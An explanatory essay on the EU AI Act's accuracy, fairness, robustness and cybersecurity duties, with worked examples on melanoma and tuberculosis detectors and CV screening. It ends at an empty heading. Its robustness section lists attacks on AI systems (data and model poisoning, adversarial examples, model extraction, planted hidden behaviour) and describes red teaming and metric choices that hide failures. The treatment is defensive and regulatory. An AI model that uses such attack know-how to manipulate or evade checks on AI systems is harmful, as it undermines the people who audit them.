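For some properties, a mathematical proof can replace testing, because it covers every input that meets its assumptions rather than only the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification, which means proving statements about programs, used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs, which a computer checks, total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

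The proofs establish that certain test programs built from the libraries finish without crashing or misusing memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers 239 such programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, no amount of testing could give as much assurance. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini could not name a practical problem for which proof gave nearly complete assurance. They worried that a proof may contain a mistake and that its model may not match the real machine. Machine checking largely removes the worry about mistakes, but the model may still not match the machine.

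All 123 libraries are ordinary code, written line by line to do something a programmer can specify. A provider of recruitment software could use such proofs to show that its program never crashes on a malformed CV or that it logs every decision. The provider could not prove that the tool finds suitable applicants, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "suitable". Researchers can certify some narrow properties of neural networks, such as that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, but an unchanged output can still be wrong.

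### The quantities in the AI Act

The Act covers parts of the engineering definition of reliability and omits others.

| Engineering quantity | Position under the Act for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Success or error rate | Required in the form of accuracy, whose level and metrics the provider declares in the instructions |
| Failure rate or probability of failure on demand | Not required by name; the provider may choose one as a metric or threshold for testing under Article 9 |
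| Stated conditions | Required: the intended purpose, and known circumstances that may affect accuracy |
| Stated time | Performance throughout the system's life, with monitoring after sale, but no probability of lasting a given period |
| Confidence bound, such as 3/n | Not required |
| Same result on repeated runs | Unclear |
| Formal proof | Not required |

Article 15's duty to "perform consistently" leaves unclear whether a system must give the same result when it is run again on the same input. Read literally, the duty requires only a steady level of accuracy. A screening tool that rejects 4% of suitable applicants every month would then comply, even if a second run on the same applications would reject a different 4%. Given the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights, a court could read the article more strictly and hold that a tool is not consistent if it accepts an applicant and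 later rejects the same CV. A provider that runs each test case only once would have no evidence that its tool meets this stricter standard.

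## Accuracy, overall and for different groups

A screening tool can give a CV the same score on every run and still reject too many suitable applicants. Article 15 of the AI Act therefore requires accuracy as well as consistency. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online edition of the text, has three paragraphs on the subject:

1. The provider must design and develop the system so that it achieves an "appropriate level of accuracy".
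2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology authorities, which maintain a country's standards of measurement.
3. The provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider's technical documentation to list the metrics used, explain why they suit the system, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for particular groups of people. The documentation must also describe any trade-offs the provider made between the Act's requirements.

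None of these provisions sets a required level of accuracy. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, treats "appropriate accuracy" as an open question in its issue paper *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025). In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, found that the Act offers providers "limited operational guidance".

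### Accuracy as performance of the task

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks the European standards organisations to write the harmonised standards. It defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform "the task for which it has been designed", and distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which is only one of several possible metrics.

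The definition followed a complaint in early 2022 from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, that the proposed Act relied on accuracy metrics, which are often misleading. *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request* (Shrishak, 2023) gives the example of a cancer test that scores well on accuracy while missing many people who have cancer. The Commission put the broader definition in its first request, in May 2023, and kept it in the second. Shrishak welcomed the definition but still considered the word "accuracy" misleading.

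The Commission addressed its decision only to the standards organisations, so a court need not follow its definition of accuracy. But the wording of the Act supports that definition. Annex IV links the expected level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose, and Article 15 refers to accuracy "metrics" in the plural, which would be odd if accuracy were a single metric.

Under the broader meaning of accuracy, a high share of correct predictions is not always enough to show compliance. If only 5% of applicants are suitable for a job, a screening tool that rejects everyone is correct 95% of the time, but it cannot identify the suitable applicants. The definition does not specify which measure the provider should use instead.

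In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) divide that problem into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result to accept. They argue that each choice involves a value judgement as well as a technical one. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of the skin.

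### Which errors to count

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with an app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy. Such a figure can mean little. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 skin lesions are melanomas. A program that labels every lesion healthy is right about the other 99,800, so it is 99.8% accurate even though it misses every melanoma.

We can compare this program with two detectors that examine the pictures. The sensitive one flags anything doubtful, and the selective one flags only the clearer cases. Recall is the share of melanomas that a detector flags, specificity is the share of healthy lesions that it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas.

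| | Always "healthy" | Sensitive detector | Selective detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 200 | 0 | 180 | 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9,980 | 998 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Precision | No alarms | 1.8% | 9.1% |

The program that finds nothing has the highest accuracy of the three because accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. But a missed melanoma may go untreated, while a false alarm causes the patient an anxious wait and an unnecessary examination.

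One way to correct this is to multiply each missed melanoma by a factor U, which states how many false alarms would do the same harm. The program that always answers "healthy" then does 200 × U units of harm. The sensitive detector misses 20 melanomas and raises 9,980 false alarms, so it does 20 × U + 9,980. It does less harm if

180 × U > 9,980, or U > 55.4

The sensitive detector is therefore better than doing nothing only if a missed cancer counts for more than about 55 false alarms. The selective detector is better than doing nothing if that number, U, is above about 10, and it is the best of the three options until U reaches about 112. Above that, the sensitive detector does the least harm.

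Most people would probably set U far above 55 for a cancer that can kill, but the value depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If nearly 10,000 unnecessary referrals take up dermatologists' appointments, patients with melanoma also wait longer.

### Whether to combine the results

Developers often merge several metrics into one score, which makes systems easier to compare. Merging them requires a judgement about how far good performance on one metric makes up for poor performance on another, and the provider may make this judgement without noticing.

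Balanced accuracy, for example, is the average of recall and specificity. It gives the sensitive detector 90%, the selective one 74.5% and the program that always answers "healthy" 50%. Because there are 499 healthy lesions for every melanoma, balanced accuracy counts one missed melanoma as much as 499 false alarms. If melanoma were twice as common, a missed melanoma would count as much as only 249 false alarms, although it would be just as bad for the patient.

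The F-score combines precision and recall. In its basic form, it is higher for the selective detector (0.15) than for the sensitive one (0.03). Developers can give recall more weight by raising a parameter called β, but the effect is hard to predict. With β at 2, which is meant to make recall twice as important as precision, the selective detector still scores much higher. The sensitive one scores higher only when β exceeds about 7. The same results therefore produce a different winner under accuracy, balanced accuracy and the F-score.

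In an example from the accuracy guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), a provider builds software to separate false complaints from true ones. The provider's main worry is that the software will treat true complaints as false. It chooses a metric called AUROC, the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC is a reasonable way to compare models, but it does not measure how many true complaints the software will treat as false once it is in use.

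Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting each metric separately, so that an auditor can see which errors the provider was more willing to accept. Annex IV requires separate figures for groups of people but does not expressly require them for different kinds of error. Even with separate reporting, the provider must still make a value judgement later, when it sets minimums for recall and precision.

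### Which cases to test

The third choice concerns the test data and the estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the developer tests the sensitive detector in a specialist clinic where a fifth of the lesions are melanomas. With the same recall and specificity as before, 69% of its alarms are correct, compared with 1.8% in the general population, where 0.2% of lesions are melanomas. A general practitioner who read only the clinic's result would greatly overestimate how often the alarms are correct.

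If several pictures of one patient are split between the training and test data, the detector may do well on the test because it has already seen that patient's skin. Keeping all of a patient's pictures in the same set avoids this. AESIA describes a similar precaution for complaints, where the provider computes an identifier from each text to check that no complaint appears in both sets.

Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or age, the same in each set. Matching every combination of many characteristics takes a very large dataset, so developers often match each characteristic separately. A test set can then contain the right shares of women and of patients with dark skin, but hardly any women with dark skin. The choice of characteristics also determines which patients the test set represents well.

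Uncertainty is also greatest for the smallest groups. The sensitive detector's recall of 90% is calculated from 200 melanomas, however many healthy lesions the test contains, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%. If 20 of those melanomas were on dark skin and the detector found 18, its recall for that group would also be 90%, but the interval would run from about 68% to 99%. Even if it had found all 20, the 3/n upper bound on its miss rate would be about 15%. A provider that reports only the two 90% figures does not show that the one for dark skin is much less certain.

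### What result to accept

The fourth choice is the acceptance threshold, which sets how much harm is tolerable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it the most obvious value judgement of the four. The threshold depends heavily on what the detector replaces. If a hospital uses it instead of a dermatologist for the yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologist. If general practitioners use it as an extra aid for patients who would otherwise get no specialist check, a lower level of performance may be enough.

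A provider that compares the detector with people still has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best one, and decide whether the detector must do better on recall, precision or both. One could also argue for a stricter standard than for people, because patients find it harder to contest a machine's decision. When the software does something new, the provider has no comparison to use and has to judge the possible harm directly.

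Whether a detector meets the threshold also depends on the earlier choices. Suppose the provider requires a recall of 88%. The sensitive detector passes if the test uses its measured recall of 90%, but fails if the test uses the lower end of the confidence interval, which is 85%. Article 15 does not specify which to use.

### Who may decide what a missed cancer is worth

The Act does not say who sets U, so the provider has to. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not expect the draft accuracy standard to change this. They think it will support good procedure but leave the hard judgements to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act. A notified body would review the provider's reasoning for a melanoma detector, which is a medical device, but not for a recruitment tool.

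The provider is poorly placed to set U alone, because it has a reason to set U too low if it wants satisfied customers. Customers notice false alarms at once, because these take up staff time. They may learn of a missed melanoma much later, or never, if the patient goes to another hospital.

Alternatively, the provider could supply an adjustable detector, publish its results at several settings and let the hospital choose. The hospital knows how many appointments it can offer, and doctors already make comparable decisions in screening programmes. Patients could help choose too, since both kinds of error affect them. This would work less well for CV screening, where the employer has to hold the extra interviews but the applicants are harmed when the system misses them.

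Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using U at all assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. But a hospital that chooses between the two detectors makes this comparison even if it never names a number. If it picks the selective detector over the sensitive one, it acts as if U were below 112. Writing the number down at least allows patients and authorities to challenge it, and the duty in Annex IV to justify the metrics gives authorities a basis for asking for it.

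### Bias and group figures under the Act

A good overall result can hide poor performance for one group. If the sensitive detector found 171 of 180 melanomas on light skin (95%) but only 9 of 20 on dark skin (45%), its overall recall would still be 90%.

Article 10 addresses this problem through the data. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), it requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not define bias. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) uses a 2021 Commission definition: "systematic and repeatable errors" that create unfair outcomes.

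Such errors can also arise outside the data. Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment software as a chain in which one component extracts facts from the CV, another turns them into numbers, and others score the applicants and draw up a shortlist. If the first component misreads an unusual layout, good training data for the scoring model will not help. The group figures in Annex IV can reveal such a fault because they cover the whole system's performance.

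The Annex requires the provider to report these figures but not to make them equal. Recording a recall of 95% for light skin and 45% for dark skin would satisfy the duty to document. An authority would then have to argue that 45% is not an "appropriate" level for patients the provider intends the detector for. The provider could then improve the detector or limit its intended purpose to light skin. Limiting the purpose would remove the unsafe use but leave patients with dark skin without a detector.

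The Annex also does not list the groups to compare, so what a provider finds can depend on which groups it chooses. Suppose a screening tool is tested on 100 suitable applicants from each of four groups, and misses 8 of the older women, 2 of the older men, 2 of the younger women and 8 of the younger men. The miss rate is 5% for women, for men, for older applicants and for younger ones. Only a comparison that combines sex and age shows that the rate is four times as high for older women as for older men. Lawyers call a disadvantage that exists only in such a combination "intersectional discrimination", and Meding reports that it remains unclear whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises it as a separate category.

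### Calibration and equal error rates

Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, which compare a system's results for different groups. One is calibration, which requires scores to match the actual share of suitable applicants in each group. For example, 80% of the applicants in each group who receive a score of 80% should be suitable. Another metric, equal error rates, requires the tool to reject the same share of suitable applicants in each group and select the same share of unsuitable ones.

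A system generally cannot meet both demands when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a score of either 80% or 20%, the scores are correct for both groups, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 80% | 500, of whom 400 are suitable | 200, of whom 160 are suitable |
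| Applicants with a score of 20% | 500, of whom 100 are suitable | 800, of whom 160 are suitable |
| Suitable applicants in total | 500 | 320 |
| Suitable applicants missed | 100 (20%) | 160 (50%) |
| Unsuitable applicants interviewed | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet a suitable applicant from group B is two and a half times as likely to miss out on an interview as one from group A. To bring the miss rate in group B down to 20%, the employer could interview 480 of its 800 low-scoring applicants, chosen at random. It would then interview 62% of the unsuitable applicants in group B, compared with 20% in group A. It would also treat two people with the same low score differently because of their group. If the groups were defined by sex or ethnic origin, this difference in treatment could itself be unlawful discrimination.

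Meding cites proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that the conflict exists. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and a provider can't count on either. But a better tool can narrow the gaps between groups, so a provider can't use the proofs to excuse every difference it reports.

The base rates may also be wrong. A developer usually learns who was "suitable" from past decisions, such as whom managers hired or promoted. If those managers underrated parents, the data will label too few parents suitable, and a tool that matches the data will appear calibrated while repeating the managers' mistake. Someone has to examine how the employer arrived at the labels before accepting a difference in base rates as a fact about applicants.

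Because the metrics conflict, a provider can choose the one that makes its product look best, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The company in the example could truthfully advertise that its scores mean the same for both groups and leave out that its system misses half the suitable applicants in group B. Annex IV requires metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts" but does not specify which ones. The main protection is the provider's duty to justify its choice, which works only if someone competent reads the justification.

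### Fairness metrics and discrimination law

EU law defines discrimination without using any of these metrics. Discrimination is direct when an employer treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, and indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Neither kind requires intent, and an employer can sometimes justify indirect discrimination.

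Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call European courts' approach "contextual equality". In each case a judge decides which group suffered the disadvantage, whom to compare it with, and whether the disadvantage was serious enough. European courts have used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" instead of fixed thresholds, whereas American law has a rule of thumb for the size of an unlawful gap.

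Two cases described by Wachter and colleagues show that a finding of disadvantage can depend on the comparison a court requires. A German foundation offered a scholarship only to people who had passed Germany's first state law examination. Maniero, an applicant with a law degree from another country, alleged indirect ethnic discrimination. The Court of Justice rejected the claim because no evidence before it showed that the rule affected one ethnic group more than others. Sweden's Labour Court, by contrast, didn't require a comparison with a specific ethnic group. It accepted that a requirement to speak Swedish could put anyone who was not Swedish at a disadvantage, but ruled for the employer because the job justified the requirement.

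A programmer cannot turn such reasoning into a formula to run on every new model. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of the law, since the same gap may be trivial in one setting and part of a long-standing injustice in another. A company that built one fairness metric into its software would be making a decision that belongs to judges.

A statistic can serve as evidence of discrimination. Rejected applicants often recognise discrimination by a person from a remark or a pattern of behaviour, but a screening tool gives them no such sign. Without statistics, they may never learn that they have a claim. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard measure. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect.

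A disparity that looks like discrimination in overall figures can disappear when applications for different posts are considered separately. Suppose 250 women and 550 men apply for two posts, and women make up 37% of those rejected but only 19% of those accepted. For the first post, 200 women and 200 men apply, and 10% of each group succeed. For the second, 50 women and 350 men apply, and half of each group succeed. Within each post, women make up the same share of those rejected as of those accepted.

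A judge still has to decide whether it is right to separate the posts. If the employer had steered women towards the more competitive post, separating the two would hide the discrimination. The measure gives the parties common figures to argue about but does not decide the case, and Wachter and colleagues intend it to do no more. It is a good answer to the complaint that statistics are useless in court, but a provider cannot use it to certify its own tool as free from discrimination.

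### Using sensitive data to detect bias

Measuring a tool's results by ethnic origin requires data on the applicants' ethnic origin. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such "special categories" of data, which also include health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

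The Digital Omnibus moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Deployers of these systems may now use the data too, and so can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer could therefore check a screening tool's results for its own applicants instead of relying on the provider's test. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias, although providers of high-risk systems will still have their separate duty under Article 10. The European Parliament and Council wanted the permission to apply before that duty does, so that providers could prepare.

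This processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. Whoever uses the data must limit access, apply safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and record why the processing was necessary. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

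These safeguards protect applicants but make some checks harder. An employer that finds a higher miss rate for one ethnic group can tell the provider about the gap but cannot send the records that show it, because other parties may not access the data. After deleting the data, the employer may have to ask new applicants for their ethnic origin to check whether the next version of the tool has the same fault.

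## Robustness and cybersecurity

A provider measures an AI system's accuracy in its own tests, but conditions change once customers use the system. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, a database may stop responding, or someone may tamper with the inputs. Article 15 of the AI Act covers accidents in paragraph 4, on robustness, and deliberate attacks in paragraph 5, on cybersecurity.

### Accidents and attacks

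Under paragraph 4, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups or fail-safe plans. For example, a triage system that loses its connection to patient records could fall back on a fixed checklist or pass every case to a nurse.

Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a CV-screening tool keeps learning from the people employers hire, and scores parents with career breaks slightly too low. Employers then interview few of them, so the tool gets almost no evidence of its error, and the error may grow. The provider of a system that continues to learn after sale must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Feedback can also harm a tool whose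 model stays fixed, for instance if applicants discover which phrases score well and rewrite their CVs. Paragraph 4 does not mention such tools, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the general duty of accuracy may still require providers to address the problem.

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. It names several kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

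- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data

The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues take it to mean flaws that make such attacks possible.

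Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for what both paragraphs cover. Non-adversarial robustness means that a model keeps performing well despite noise or a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases it is used on and those it was trained on. The new disease in Ferrario's triage example caused such a shift. Adversarial robustness means that the model withstands deliberate manipulation. As a rule of thumb, Nolte and colleagues map non-adversarial robustness to paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness to paragraph 5.

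The Commission separated cybersecurity from robustness late. The expert group's 2019 guidelines and the Commission's 2020 white paper still counted resistance to attack as part of robustness, and Recital 27 of the Act keeps that usage. Some legal writers do too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, takes "robustness" in Article 15 to mean a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. An employer whose contract promises a "robust" screening tool should therefore ask whether that includes resistance to attacks.

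Nolte and colleagues find four difficulties in Article 15. Some terms are unclear, the Act regulates systems while researchers mostly test models, it does not explain how accuracy relates to measuring robustness, and it does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance.

### How resilient a system must be

Article 15 uses three standards. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, and paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as the more specific rule, which makes the appropriate level of robustness the highest possible one. They conclude that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because a provider has more control over its system's faults than over attackers who keep adapting.

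That reason fits a software fault better than an epidemic, which no provider controls. The difference may also be small in practice, because for both duties the provider must consider the intended purpose and the state of the art, balance the Act's requirements against each other, and keep the residual risk acceptable. A court that applied these limits to paragraph 4 could hardly demand every conceivable safeguard.

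Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures. The omission is strange because an attacker may get in by deceiving an employee. Deployers must take both kinds of measures to follow the instructions for use, which partly fills the gap.

### The conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity as the protection of networks, information systems and people from any event that could harm them, whether accidental or deliberate. If a technician deletes a database by mistake, the event falls under cybersecurity in the 2019 law but under robustness in the AI Act.

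Article 42 of the AI Act links the two definitions. A high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues infer from this that the broader definition may apply to the AI Act too, which would contradict the narrow wording of paragraph 5. If a certificate covers both break-ins and accidental data loss, its holder can use it for paragraph 5, but it is unclear whether the part on data loss counts towards paragraph 4. The likely result is duplicate paperwork, because the provider can submit the same evidence again under robustness.

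Legislators may still remove the conflict, because they are negotiating a replacement for the 2019 law. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) predicted adoption in late 2026 or, more likely, 2027.

Providers can also show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a paragraph to Article 42 under which a high-risk system that meets those requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, again only as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The paragraph repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act to make the rule easier to find. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new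 paragraph has applied since 2 August 2026, more than a year before the Article 15 requirements apply.

A provider taking this route might secure its servers but neglect the model. Recital 77 addresses that risk by calling for the assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks as well as ordinary break-ins. Punzi and colleagues include this recital in their questions for developers.

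### Robustness of what, and to what

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the idea into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what"), and which changes must the system withstand ("robustness to what")?

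The answers depend on three things, which Tamponi and colleagues call contextual drivers:

- The use case covers the task and the place where people use the system. A self-driving car needs protection against manipulated inputs, while an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not.
- The data determine what can go wrong. Images suffer from blur and bad lighting, and text from typing errors and unusual wording.
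- The model matters because different designs, and even different training settings, react differently to the same change.

Two medical studies show how much the tests can differ. Both used the same general type of neural network to find disease in images, and both compared how well it separated sick from healthy patients before and after a change in test conditions. The first tested a network that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The second trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays. Neither study covered both attacks and a new patient population.

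Suppose a provider sells a tuberculosis detector that finds 92% of cases in testing. The provider decides beforehand that this share, the recall, may fall by at most three percentage points when conditions change. It then tests the detector on 200 patients with tuberculosis in each of four situations.

| Situation | Cases found, out of 200 | Recall | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital and scanner | 184 | 92% | Baseline |
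| New scanner, similar patients | 181 | 90.5% | Yes |
| New population, many of them with HIV | 152 | 76% | No |
| Original images, altered by an attacker | 50 | 25% | No |

The detector fails on the new population because tuberculosis often looks different in the X-rays of people with HIV. Whether the detector is robust therefore depends on the change or attack it faces. Its recall is robust to a change of scanner, but the detector is not robust to that change of population or to that attack.

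How Article 15 applies depends partly on the detector's intended purpose. If the provider intends it for hospitals across Europe, many of which treat patients with HIV, the result for the new population is strong evidence against compliance. Like the provider of the melanoma detector, it could restrict the intended purpose, in this case to patients without HIV. It is also debatable whether a different population counts as an "error, fault or inconsistency" under paragraph 4, since nothing has gone wrong in the hospital. Nolte and colleagues read that paragraph as covering distribution shift, which suits the Act's aim of protecting health. Even on a narrower reading, the provider would still have to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy for the intended patients.

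Paragraph 5 covers the result under attack and requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A court would want to know who could alter the images, how easily they could do it, and what harm it would cause.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, propose that the provider replace the word "robust" with a claim that names the system or component, the condition and the acceptance criterion. For example, the provider could claim that the detector's recall stays within three percentage points of 92% on a particular new scanner. An auditor can check that claim, and a hospital can see that it does not extend to a different population.

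### Whole systems, choice of metric, and time

The table describes the model's answers to altered images, but hospitals use the model as part of a larger system. If the hospital's software takes each image directly from the scanner and rejects any file that someone has changed, an attacker may never reach the model. Conversely, a sound model may give wrong answers if a software update causes it to receive badly cropped images. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component and combine the results. Combining them is difficult because, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, components that pass their own tests can still interact in ways that cause a failure.

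Tests of the complete system address this more directly. The checks that Buscemi and colleagues list for Article 15 include stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, and "red teaming", in which testers play the attacker. They also include "chaos engineering", in which engineers cause failures on purpose to see how the system responds. In a hospital trial, they might disconnect the patient database and check whether the detector warns its users or keeps running on incomplete information without a warning.

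The provider's choice of metric can also determine whether a system looks robust. Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and on altered data, so a metric that hides errors also hides the gap. Suppose the 200 patients with tuberculosis are among 10,000 people, and the detector raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy ones in every situation. Its accuracy, measured as the share of all answers that are correct, is 94.9% in the original hospital, 94.6% in the new population and 93.6% under attack. If this accuracy may fall by up to three percentage points, the detector passes all the tests, including the attack that made it miss three-quarters of the sick patients. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", by analogy with the fairness hacking that Meding describes, and want standards to specify which metrics providers may use.

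The Act also leaves unclear over what period a system must stay robust. Article 15 refers to the system's "lifecycle", which might include its design and withdrawal, while Article 12 on record-keeping refers to its "lifetime", which might mean only the years of use. The difference probably matters little for testing, because the Act generally does not apply to systems still in development. Nolte and colleagues suggest that "lifecycle" may require providers to consider robustness from the design stage instead of checking for it at the end.

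For "consistent" performance, they propose looking at the variance of a metric, meaning how widely it varies around its average. Some of that variation is chance. If the detector's true recall is 92% and it processes 200 cases a month, its measured recall will range from about 88% to 96% in most months without any change in the system. A provider therefore cannot treat one month at 88% as proof of a decline. But if it sets its alarm threshold low enough to ignore such months, it will take longer to notice a real decline.

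### What a mathematical certificate proves

Testing a model against known attacks does not show whether a stronger attack would succeed. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the model's answer to a particular input stays the same under every change of one kind, up to a certain size.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard result for a widely used method. It works as follows:

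1. The software makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each. A number σ sets the strength of the noise.
2. The model classifies every noisy copy.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the system's answer for the original image.
4. From the counts, the software estimates a lower limit pA for the probability of the most frequent answer and an upper limit pB for the probability of the runner-up.
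5. The system's answer then cannot change as long as the image moves by less than the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal, bell-shaped curve. Since 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

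The reason is that altering an image also shifts its whole cloud of noisy copies, and most of the shifted cloud still overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which model's leading answer would lose votes fastest as the cloud moves. With two possible answers, a change of size d lowers that answer's share of the votes from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. With σ = 0.5, the leading answer keeps its majority until d reaches 0.64. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any model.

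The two probabilities are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If all 100 noisy copies get the same answer, the 3/n rule from reliability testing gives a pA of at least about 97% with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified distance is then 0.94. Raising it to about 2 takes 100,000 unanimous copies. Certification is therefore slow, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of copies in the tens or hundreds of thousands per input.

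### Why certificates miss most of the disturbances in the law

The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker can change one pixel by 64% of the full range, or 100 pixels by 6.4% each. If a new scanner made every pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale X-ray brighter by one step out of 255, no doctor would notice, but the distance would be 224/255, or 0.88, which is outside the certified range. The certificate would then not guarantee that the detector gives the same answer, though it may well do so.

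Most of the accidents in paragraph 4 are even less like a small change to a given input. A broken sensor or an empty field in a patient record can alter the input completely. A patient from a new population is not an altered version of an earlier patient, so there is no original answer for the system to preserve. The software could certify the new patient's X-ray, but that would only show that the answer is stable. A detector that misses tuberculosis in people with HIV may give the same wrong answer when the X-ray changes slightly.

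Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate measures the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer, and it does not show that the current answer is right. A useless model that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every input, and an image that an attacker has already altered can receive one too. Ordinary certificates also do not cover rotated images, hidden behaviour planted during training, or the theft of a model. Cullen and colleagues fear that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other protection.

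That judgement is harsh on the mathematics, since the guarantees hold as stated, but it is a fair warning to anyone who would use a certificate as evidence of compliance. A certificate can support a claim about one kind of adversarial example in paragraph 5, but it provides no evidence about data poisoning and very little about compliance with paragraph 4.

### Certified and tested robustness in 2025 and 2026

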